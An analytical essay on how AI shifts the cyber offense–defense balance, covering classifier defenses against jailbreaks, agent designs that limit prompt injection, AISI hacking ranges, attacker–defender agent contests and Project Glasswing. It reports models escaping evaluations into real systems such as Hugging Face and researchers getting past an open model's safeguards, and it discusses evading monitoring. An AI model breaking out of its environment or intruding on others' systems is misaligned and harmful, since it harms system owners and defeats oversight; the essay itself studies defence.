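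Contests like these go out of date as models and attackers improve, so organizers need to repeat them. In October 2026, the security company Gray Swan relaunched its public contest with $300,000 in prizes for breaking leading models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

### False alarms and layers

A strict filter also blocks honest users. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a filter catches 90% of attacks but also flags 0.5% of harmless requests. Out of 10,000 requests, it flags about 50 harmless ones and, on average, 0.9 attacks, so about 98% of its alarms are false even though its error rates sound low.

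Anthropic reduced this problem by using two stages. A check that takes little compute screens everything, and a more accurate classifier decides only the suspicious cases. The first check can then raise many false alarms without annoying users.

| | First improved version | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused because of the classifiers | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | about 1% |

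The defense refuses 500 of every million harmless requests instead of 3,800. A company is more likely to keep running a defense that refuses so few of them.

Several filters can also be layered so that each catches attacks that another misses. But one input may get past all of them, as one decoy can fool several missile interceptors, and adaptive attackers look for such inputs.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that combining several weak defenses for image classifiers gave little more protection than using one of them. Nasr and colleagues also got past combined filters. Anthropic reports that its check of the model's internal activity catches attacks that its other classifier misses, and vice versa. That is a better reason to combine them than simply having more layers, though attackers will now look for attacks that both miss.

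### Limiting what an agent can do

Another approach is to limit the damage attackers can do if they fool the model. In a "plan-then-execute" design, an agent fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside material, so an instruction hidden in an email can't add a new action, such as sending a file to a stranger.

Nasr and colleagues left these designs out of their retest because their attack was certain to fail in most of the scenarios. Their exclusion is a different kind of evidence from withstanding attacks in a test. The protection comes from the order in which the agent works, which a more persuasive attack doesn't change.

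In a related design, ordinary software outside the model checks every action against fixed rules. In a small test of one such system, adaptive attacks succeeded a few percent of the time, about as often as fixed attacks. The test used a weak model and a single handwritten type of attack, so a more determined attacker might do better.

These designs also restrict what an agent can do. An agent can plan in advance how to summarize a document, but it can't plan how to carry out the instructions in a colleague's email until it has read them. Nasr and colleagues recommend testing on tasks like the second, where outside text has to influence the agent's actions and an attacker can still exploit that influence.

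## AI hacking tests against networks that nobody defends

Researchers also test AI models as attackers by switching off a model's safeguards, connecting it to a simulated company network and seeing how far it gets. During 2026 the best models went from breaking into a small, weakly protected network some of the time to breaking into a much better protected one every time. In these tests, no security team watched the network or tried to remove the intruder.

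A cyber range is a simulated network of computers and services on which people or AI models can practice attacks. AISI has usually chained the weaknesses in its ranges, so that each step of an attack makes the next one possible. Earlier tests used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was solving 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists other drawbacks of the puzzles, including that they are unrealistic and represent defensive monitoring poorly.

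### The Last Ones and Zero Energy

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack to steal data from a small company's internal database. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model can use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in one attempt.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in April 2026. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how often models completed AISI's ranges during the year, including Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system.

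| Model | Range | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The figures for the newer Mythos Preview come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, which reports three successes for GPT-5.5 instead of two. Ten attempts are too few to compare models precisely. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap as wide as 3 successes versus 6 would occur about 37% of the time.

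By summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could nearly complete the hacking test The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Models that anyone can download were about seven months behind. The Decoder adds that the test can't show whether a model fails because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of its plan during a long attack.

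Models also got further when AISI let them use more tokens, and they were still improving at the 100-million-token limit. In terms of the contest success function F(A,D), AISI measured success at several levels of attacking effort A, but at only one very low level of defense D.

Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, raised D. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, and security experts reviewed the design. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reports that it left no deliberate way in, so the models had to find one the designers hadn't planned. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that both Astra models did original security research along the way, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

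*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's best attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in 12 attempts suggest a true success rate above about 78% on this network. Both models succeeded in every attempt they finished, so they differ only in time and cost.

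The conditions of the test differed from a real attack in several ways.

| Condition | Effect on the attacker |
|---|---|
| AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards | Easier than for a user of the public version |
| Automated security controls, but no team watching or responding | Easier |
| A setup error gave the models extra access to internal systems | Easier, though they had no login details |
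| No internet access | Probably harder |
| Smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users | Fewer ways in, but less to search |

Because of the setup error, the models effectively started with a foothold inside the network. The result is strong evidence that they can find their own way through a carefully built network once they have a foothold, but weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version.

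AISI concludes that the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can either devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal, or find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, also found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two evaluations may have used different standards for "hardened".

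AISI describes the Zero Energy result as a floor on what the models can do, since better prompting or larger budgets might reveal more. That is reasonable as a description of their skill, but a security team at a real company could push their success rate well below the 100% they achieved in the test.

### What a missing defender changes

Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and would always succeed if nobody interfered. If a defender notices and stops each step with probability p, the attack succeeds with probability

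(1 − p)^20

| Situation | Chance of stopping each step | Steps | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defender | 0% | 20 | 100% |
| Some monitoring | 5% | 20 | 36% |
| Better monitoring | 10% | 20 | 12% |
| Better monitoring, quieter attacker | 2% | 20 | 67% |
| Better monitoring, quieter attacker who needs twice as many steps | 2% | 40 | 45% |

Even a small chance of stopping an attacker at each step adds up over a long attack, so attackers benefit from being quieter. In a 20-step attack, an attacker who reduces the chance of being stopped at each step from 10% to 2% succeeds more than five times as often, and still gains a lot if caution doubles the number of steps. Caution stops helping only when it adds steps as fast as it reduces the risk at each one. For example, with 40 steps and a 5% chance of being stopped at each, 13% of attacks succeed, about the same as with 20 steps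 and a 10% chance.

The models in AISI's ranges had little reason to avoid detection, because The Last Ones carried no penalty for setting off alerts and Zero Energy had nobody to respond to them. An analyst might estimate p by running a monitoring program on records of these attacks and counting how many steps it flags. This snapshot estimate would probably overstate how well the monitoring works, because attackers who knew about the program would try to avoid its alerts.

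It isn't clear how fast models are getting better at evasion. Irregular tested it separately and found almost no change between GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 51%, and the newer GPT-6 Astra, which scored 52%. Between the same two models, scores rose from 94% to 100% for simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% for finding and exploiting flaws. If evasion is improving this slowly, testing on a range without defenders overstates how much more dangerous the newer model is to a company with good monitoring. However, these scores come from short exercises and can't be converted into a value for p.

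Attackers can also win by being fast, because a security team needs time to confirm an alert and shut them out. Suppose the team notices each of the 20 steps with probability 10% but takes four hours to respond. If the attack lasts 15.4 hours, like GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt, the attacker completes about five more steps during those four hours. The team can then stop the attack only if it notices one of the first 15 steps, and 21% of attacks succeed. If the attack lasts 5.3 hours, the team has to notice one of the first five steps, and 59% succeed.

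*BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated defense, notes that companies have long automated attack detection and some routine responses, but people still make the larger decisions. Raising alerts faster won't help much if nobody reads them until the next morning.

If 12% of attempts succeed and each costs $168, an attacker who tries one company after another pays about $1,400 per success. The true figure would be a little lower, because a defender cuts failed attempts short. Monitoring that stops 88% of attacks is very valuable to each company that has it, but this kind of crime would still be profitable at such a low cost per success.

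### Competitions between attacking and defending agents

Researchers can put AI agents on both sides to learn how defenders affect the result. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs*, ran 23 matches on a commercial hacking platform. In each match, two teams received identical computers with security flaws. One agent on each team defended the team's computer while another attacked the opponents' computer. The defending agent had full control of its own machine, while the attacking agent received only the address of its target. All the agents used the Claude Sonnet 4 model, and each match lasted 15 minutes.

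| Result | Teams (of 46) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into the opponents' machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Repaired at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Repaired a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Repaired a flaw, kept all services running and kept intruders out | 7 | 15.2% |

Defense looks almost twice as successful as attack if a repair alone counts as success, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The advantage disappears when defenders also have to keep their services running. Defending agents often broke something by changing settings unrelated to the flaw. In 10 of the 11 matches with a winner, the two teams had equal attack scores and the team with better uptime won.

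Balassone and colleagues conclude that attack and defense are near parity under these conditions, but the data don't rule out a sizable advantage for either side. The gap between 28.3% and 23.9% favors attackers by 4 percentage points, with a margin of error that runs from 14 points in favor of defenders to 22 in favor of attackers. The matches were also too short for long attacks, and people sometimes had to redirect the agents.

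A more basic problem is that breaking into a machine and repairing a flaw are different tasks, so comparing their success rates doesn't show how much the repairs helped. In the match records, attackers broke into 8 of the 25 machines whose defenders had repaired a flaw (32%) and 5 of the 21 whose defenders had not (24%). The repairs probably didn't make the machines easier to enter. Some flaws were easier for everyone to find, so the same machines tended to be both repaired and broken into, and a repair made after an intrusion came too late to prevent it. Measuring the benefit of defense requires attacking the same network with and without a defender.

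Uptime is also a problem outside competitions. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. An attacking agent can easily tell whether it got in, and it can usually try again if it fails. A defending agent has no such clear sign of success, and it works on the systems it is supposed to protect. If the business shuts down, its directors may not care much whether an intruder or a botched repair caused it. Chismon therefore thinks a person has to weigh each defensive action, which slows the response.

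### The same network with and without a defender

In April 2026, AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, which others had already begun to do. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) compares attacks on the same simulated networks with and without AI defenders. The attacker, always Claude Opus 4.6, had 60 minutes to capture flags, each on a different machine. The table shows how many it captured when the same model also ran the defense.

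| Defense | Network of 6 machines | Network of 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 20 |
| One agent guarding one machine | 4 | 18 to 21, depending on the machine |
| One agent on every machine | 0 | 0 |
| One agent in control of every machine | 0 | 0 |

Guarding a single machine achieved little because the attacker could switch to another. The smaller network had two web servers with the same weakness, and when an agent protected one, the attacker went in through the other. The larger network had ten such servers.

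The zeros need more cautious interpretation because, on the larger network, the defending agents kept the attacker out by making every server unreachable. That would also have shut out the company's customers, and it would have counted as a failure in the competitions. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues counted flags and captured machines but did not score uptime. The defenders also had administrator access from the start, which is realistic because companies control their own networks.

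Two exercises on more complex, professional ranges gave mixed results. In both, the defenders had a map of the network, its passwords and a 30-minute head start. In a military scenario, the attacker took over all 16 machines when there was no defender, but none when there was one. In a company network, the defender cut the number of captured machines by 45% and slowed the attacker to a third of its earlier speed.

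A smaller model then defended the same company network and noticed the attacker ten times sooner than Opus had. It still lost 11 of 13 machines, the same number as were lost with no defender, partly because it never changed the passwords and accidentally locked itself out. This defender was good only at noticing the attacker, but the p in the calculation above covers both noticing a step and stopping it.

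Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect ranges with AI defenders to remain difficult as models improve, because both sides will use the better models. Their experiments can't test this because every contest with a defender used the same attacking model. The balance may also shift even if both sides improve equally. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, equal improvement helps attackers at first and defenders later. Researchers could test the prediction by repeating the contests on the same networks with each new generation of models on both sides.

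Such contests would be more useful if they also measured how long attackers stay hidden. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) describes a design that does this. One AI model attacks, imitating five known hacking groups in turn, and an AI defender starts 30 minutes before it. The researchers record what gave the attacker away and the time between its first visible action and the defender's first detection. They could extend the design by telling the attacker what gave it away, letting it try again, and measuring how much longer it stays hidden.

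### Real systems with little protection

A common reply is that many real networks have nobody watching them either. In 2026 AI developers accidentally produced evidence for this when models they were testing got out of the test and into other people's systems. Martin reports that this happened over the summer with models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In most cases the models used basic means, such as exposed login details.

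In the best-known case, which was less basic, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed in July that AI agents had broken into its live systems. *BlueSTAR* reports that the agents were models under evaluation and that they took thousands of separate actions at machine speed. The security company WatchGuard quotes OpenAI as saying that the models combined stolen login details with previously unknown flaws. Anthropic reported three more incidents within days.

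Security experts told Axios that agents had strayed beyond their test environments before, but they were surprised that the AI companies lacked the controls to see it happen in real time (*AI agents have a history of escaping tests*, 2026).

These incidents show that models can get into some real organizations from outside, which the Zero Energy test couldn't show because of its setup error. They also fit the NCSC's observation, reported in Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026), that criminals using AI are exploiting familiar weaknesses. But we can't calculate a success rate from them, because companies disclosed the cases in which a model got in, and nobody has published how many systems the models tried and failed to enter.

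The share of poorly watched networks strongly affects how many attacks succeed. Suppose half of all companies have a 10% chance of stopping each step of a 20-step attack, and the other half never notice anything. The average chance of stopping a step is 5%, and if every company had that chance, 36% of attacks would succeed. With this split, 56% succeed, because attacks on the unwatched half always do.

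Attackers who can choose their targets will do even better, because they can look for companies that nobody is watching. A test range without defenders therefore gives a fairly realistic success rate for a criminal who wants money from any company. But a spy who needs documents from one well-guarded company will succeed only 12% of the time, unless the spy finds a quieter or faster way to attack.

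## The head start given to software defenders in 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Instead, through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organizations so that they could repair flaws in their software before attackers had anything comparable. Events in the months since then give a rough idea of how long this head start for defenders lasted.

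### Access before release

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and seven other partners. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also got access to the Mythos Preview model, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic believed the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. In FFmpeg, a widely used video program, it found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

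Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on June 2 that about 150 more organizations would join the project, which gave selected organizations access to the company's strongest class of model. A week later, Anthropic released a model of that class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. The selected organizations had by then had the class to themselves for nine weeks. After the release, they relied on safeguards to keep attackers from using it fully. Fable 5's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

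The research organization Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. This is awkward for a defensive program, because defenders mainly need a model to find flaws, while attackers also need it to turn them into working attacks.

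### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 22, 2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, put more than five times the usual number of patches into its latest release.

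Open-source projects, which publish their code and often depend on volunteers, moved more slowly. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 of these projects, but people still had to confirm each one, report it and write a patch. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October the company had more than 29,000 possible flaws and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them.

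Three published counts give very different impressions of how many flaws maintainers have fixed.

| Date in 2026 | What the count covers | Flaws | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | Serious flaws reported to open-source projects | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| November 2 | Every finding in Anthropic's public ledger | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |
| November 30 | Flaws in Anthropic's disclosure program | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

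The November 2 figures come from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, a security company, and the last row comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Most of the 37,966 were probably candidates that no person had checked yet, so 0.6% is a poor measure of how quickly maintainers fix flaws they know about, although VulnCheck calls its figures damning. The other two rows are more comparable, although the first covers only serious flaws. They suggest that the share fixed had not improved in six months.

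The ledger also leaves out much of the program. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits flaws that Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products and quietly patch.

VulnCheck also traced 442 entries in the public catalog of known flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. It takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number could also be this low because defenders patched the flaws before attackers could use them, so it doesn't show that the danger was exaggerated.

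Serious flaws remained after months of searching. In October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) reported that a newer, unreleased model had found more critical flaws in browsers and operating systems, including a set that let an attacker run code through Chrome after a single click. Defenders of even the most closely studied software were still some way from the saturation that Garfinkel and Dafoe described.

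### How long the lead lasted

Anyone can download and run an open model, and attackers can strip its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates that open model, which a Chinese company released in June, about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February.

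If the leading models reached Mythos Preview's level in November and open models trailed them by four to seven months, as these figures and Epoch AI's together suggested, an open equivalent would arrive between March and June 2027. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, had estimated in April that attackers would have the same abilities within a year.

Another lab nearly matched Mythos Preview's hacking ability in less than five months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and held back its weights, the files needed to run it, for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could be due to chance. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor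 Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that they got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques.

The forecast failed partly because it was based on a fixed gap. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws by having it practice finding them. AISI had also warned that its figures could not be used to predict whether open models would match the jump of April 2026.

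Defenders also could not use the whole lead. The planned release of the weights was 143 days after April 7. If someone reports a flaw on day 30 and the maintainer takes the customary 90 days to fix it, users have 23 days to install the patch before attackers can download a comparable model. If the maintainer fixes it in 30 days, users have 83 days.

Anthropic announced in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that from January 2027 it will normally give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a serious flaw. It explains that different people now find the same flaw more often, because a flaw found with one model is increasingly likely to be found with another. A long period of secrecy protects users only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime.

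### Attack reports from June to December

In June, the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI could transform hacking within months. In late August, Unit 42 said it was seeing the first wave. *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power* (Kapko, 2026) describes an attacker who used AI agents to exploit 50 applications and other weaknesses at one company in less than 10 hours. Unit 42 estimated that the same work would once have taken at least 10 days.

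On September 22, Martin reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two weeks later, according to Blanco, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert noted that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release.

By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was reporting "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. The agency had seen faster, cheaper and more persistent attacks but no new kinds, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

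Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). It had received fewer than 200 a month in the spring, so the daily rate had risen about eightfold. The FBI warned on December 5 that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

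An analyst could reasonably have concluded in mid-September that the head start had worked, and in November that it had ended. The quiet summer was weak evidence either way. Few attackers had a comparable model before September, so few attacks would have been seen even if defenders had patched nothing. The benefit of patching in June should appear as attacks that fail in October, but nobody can count the attacks that patching stopped without knowing how many would have succeeded otherwise.

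### What the counts can attribute to AI

The timing fits the release of GLM-5.3, but none of these series measures how much of the rise AI caused. The Japanese figures count reports, and a single flaw in a popular product can produce hundreds of them. Observers think many of the breaches involved AI, but the regulator's totals do not separate those from the rest. The British and American warnings concern attacks that the agencies linked to AI, but there are no published totals of other attacks for comparison.

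Speed and scale are unreliable signs that an attack used AI. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) notes that WannaCry, a 2017 program that encrypted victims' files and demanded a ransom, spread by itself to between 3 million and 16 million computers. A sudden wave of automated attacks could therefore come from software that doesn't use AI.

Investigators may also find it harder to say who or what carried out an attack. They often identify attackers by reused code, working hours and habits. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* predicts that AI will make these clues less reliable, because it can write new code for each attack and work at any hour. Defenders who use AI to watch their networks may notice break-ins they would have missed, which would raise the number of recorded break-ins even if the attacks themselves did not change.

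A comparison within the same months would be more informative and would test the head start directly. Researchers could take flaws of similar severity, some that Glasswing partners patched before September and some that they didn't, and count how often attackers exploited each group. The partners probably patched the most dangerous flaws first, so researchers would need to match the two groups carefully.

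### Renewing a defense before it wears off

Suppose a defense blocks 80% of attacks for four months, until attackers find an answer, and 20% after that. If defenders renew it once a year, it blocks on average

(4 × 80% + 8 × 20%) / 12 = 40%

If they renew it every six months, the average is (4 × 80% + 2 × 20%) / 6 = 60%. In general, with T months between renewals and T at least 4,

average = 20% + 60% × 4/T

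Each renewal of the defense per year raises the share it blocks by 20 percentage points, up to three renewals, at which point it always blocks 80%. A fourth renewal adds nothing because attackers have not yet adapted to the third.

Renewal helps less if attackers learn faster. If they need only two months to counter the measure, yearly renewal averages 30% and renewal every six months averages 40%. Defenders would have to renew the measure every three months to get back to 60%.

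These averages also depend on attacks arriving at a steady rate. Attackers who can wait will strike when the defense is weak, and it will then block only 20% of their attacks, unless defenders renew it often enough to prevent weak periods. Frequent renewal is therefore more valuable against patient spies than against criminals who need money quickly.

For Glasswing, the four months correspond to the time an open model takes to catch up, and a renewal is a stronger model that defenders get first. If a stronger model arrives every six months and open models take four months to match it, defenders have the better model two thirds of the time. If open models take six months or longer, defenders always have the better model. Anthropic appears to plan for such renewals. In October it replaced Glasswing's original arrangement with three levels of access for security professionals, which will cover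 its new models.

### Companies that install patches late

Many organizations will get little from such renewals. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls them trailing-edge organizations, which depend on old software, employ few security staff and install patches slowly. A British government survey found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks.

Suppose attackers start working on a way around a renewal the day it comes out. A company that installs the renewal late loses part of the four good months, because until then it still has the old version, which blocks 20%.

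| Delay before installing | Renewed yearly | Renewed every six months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 60% |
| Two weeks | 37.5% | 55% |
| Two months | 30% | 40% |
| Four months or more | 20% | 20% |

A company that always takes four months gets no benefit, no matter how often others renew the defense. If 32% of companies take two weeks and the rest take four months, renewing the defense every six months instead of every year raises the average across all companies from about 26% to 31%. Keeping yearly renewal but getting the slow companies down to two months would raise it slightly more, to 32%.

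The delays in the table are realistic. In March 2017 the maintainers of Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, announced a serious flaw. The credit agency Equifax patched most of its systems within days but missed one old application. Attackers entered through it in May, and Equifax did not notice for 76 days. The attackers took records on about 148 million people. An earlier audit had recommended automatic patching and a complete inventory of the company's software, but Equifax had done neither in time.

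A patch can increase the danger for companies that don't install it, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. One of the paper's two authors used Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024, to build working attacks on several serious flaws within hours, using their public descriptions and the code's change history. The record patching of summer 2026 therefore protected companies that kept up, but it also gave attackers more information about the others.

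Companies that are slow to patch their software have often escaped attack because attacking them was unprofitable. Suppose a small firm would pay a ransom of $20,000 and an attempt succeeds 10% of the time. An attempt earns $2,000 on average, so a criminal who would need $5,000 of skilled labor leaves the firm alone. If an AI agent can make the attempt for $200, the firm becomes a profitable target even though its security hasn't changed, and its record of few attacks is a poor guide to how many it will face.

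Companies usually spend more on security after a break-in. But if thousands are attacked within a few months, they will compete for the same small number of specialists. Replacing old systems can also take years. The paper, written in 2025, predicted that attacks would increase faster than these companies could respond. The reports from autumn 2026 fit that prediction, but they don't show what share of the victims were slow adopters.

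### Whether balances return to their old level

The autumn looks less alarming when compared with longer-term history. Tabarrok (2023) argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* that even technological revolutions have seldom given attackers or defenders a lasting advantage. The cost of computing has fallen by a factor of about ten million since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither overrun the internet nor disappeared. Sequencing a human genome became about a million times cheaper without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. The rate of war deaths relative to population shows no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013.

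Tabarrok suggests, tentatively, that this is because most attackers also have something to defend. Invaders have to hold the land they take, and hackers have to protect their own systems. A technology that helps them attack therefore also makes them easier to attack.

An analogy with oil leads to a similar conclusion. In the early 2000s many people predicted that scarce oil would bring economic collapse, but they assumed that buyers would have no alternative as prices rose. If oil goes from $100 to $200 a barrel and a plastics maker can use vegetable oil for $150, its costs rise by $50 rather than $100. Likewise, a defender will buy any protection that costs less than the loss it prevents. When accurate rifles let assassins shoot from half a kilometer away, governments responded with armored cars and bulletproof glass.

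Unlike a snapshot estimate, this argument accounts for the defender adapting too. But it only sets an upper limit on the defender's losses. Suppose a new rifle costs an assassin no more than the old one, but keeping a president equally safe now costs ten times as much. If the government pays the higher cost, the number of assassinations stays the same, while the cost ratio moves tenfold in the attacker's favor. The argument is also weaker when whoever pays for protection doesn't bear the loss. The 148 million people whose records Equifax lost had no say in how much it spent on security.

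Ben Stewart, replying to Tabarrok's essay, objected that deaths in war depend on much besides the ease of attack. Machine guns and barbed wire favored defenders in the First World War, and millions died partly because neither side could win quickly. The death rates still show no overall trend, but their swings are much bigger than they look, because on the logarithmic scale used, a rise from 10 to 100 deaths per 100,000 people looks no larger than a rise from 1 to 10. The worst wars also seem to have become deadlier since 1600, perhaps because later wars involved more of the world at once.

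Some losses are permanent even if the advantage that caused them is brief. A state that conquers its neighbor while attacking is easy may keep the territory long after defense has recovered. The writer gwern made a related point that nuclear weapons able to devastate a continent are feasible, but nobody has used one, so the danger can't be estimated from past deaths. Most software attacks do less permanent damage. A company can restore encrypted files from a backup, though it cannot make stolen medical records secret again.

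Another respondent accepted that an equilibrium exists and asked how long it takes to reach and how much harm occurs on the way. Those questions are more useful to a company deciding what to do in 2026. Tabarrok's evidence covers decades and centuries, so it can't show whether the few months between a new hacking model and an effective response will be dangerous. A commenter called finm also noted that faster technology can favor attackers if part of the defense takes a fixed time. For example, a company that needs two days to decide how to respond can still act during a ten-day attack, but a ten-hour attack would end before it decided.

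### Who can let AI work unsupervised

Such fixed delays are central to Chismon's view that defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers, because a person has to weigh each action on a live system. Chismon cites security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers have technical problems and defenders have political ones. The British agency has published criteria for judging which defensive tasks a company can safely automate: the action's reach, its potential harm, the importance of the system, and whether people can predict and reverse the result. Chismon suggests starting with low-risk work, such as summarizing reports about new threats.

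Glasswing's results fit this argument quite well. Searching for flaws became much faster. It has a fairly clear measure of success, since a flaw either lets an attacker in or doesn't, and defenders can search a copy of the code without disturbing anyone. People still had to confirm flaws, agree on fixes and install them, and those steps slowed the program.

The delay varies. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a tool for companies to scan and repair their own code, they used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic thinks this went faster than the open-source work largely because companies can change their own code without going through volunteers. Chismon's objection still applies to the next step, when a customer has to install the patched version on a system it can't risk breaking.

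Defenders' gains could last because a properly repaired flaw stays repaired. GLM-5.3 cannot exploit a flaw that Mozilla removed from Firefox in April, except on computers whose owners never updated, whereas the 10-cm radar lost much of its value once U-boats avoided the surface. Developers can also use AI to check code before they release it, which attackers cannot do. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* predicts that this will shift the balance substantially toward defense in the long run, although most code now in use was written before such checks existed. It also predicts that defenders will become much better at spotting intruders, because they can see and control their whole network.

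In the renewal example, a lasting gain would raise the 20% that the defense still blocks after attackers adapt. If each yearly renewal added five percentage points to that figure, the average would rise from 40% in the first year to about 57% in the sixth, even if the four good months did not improve. New code could lower the 20% if companies use AI to write software faster than they use it to check software.
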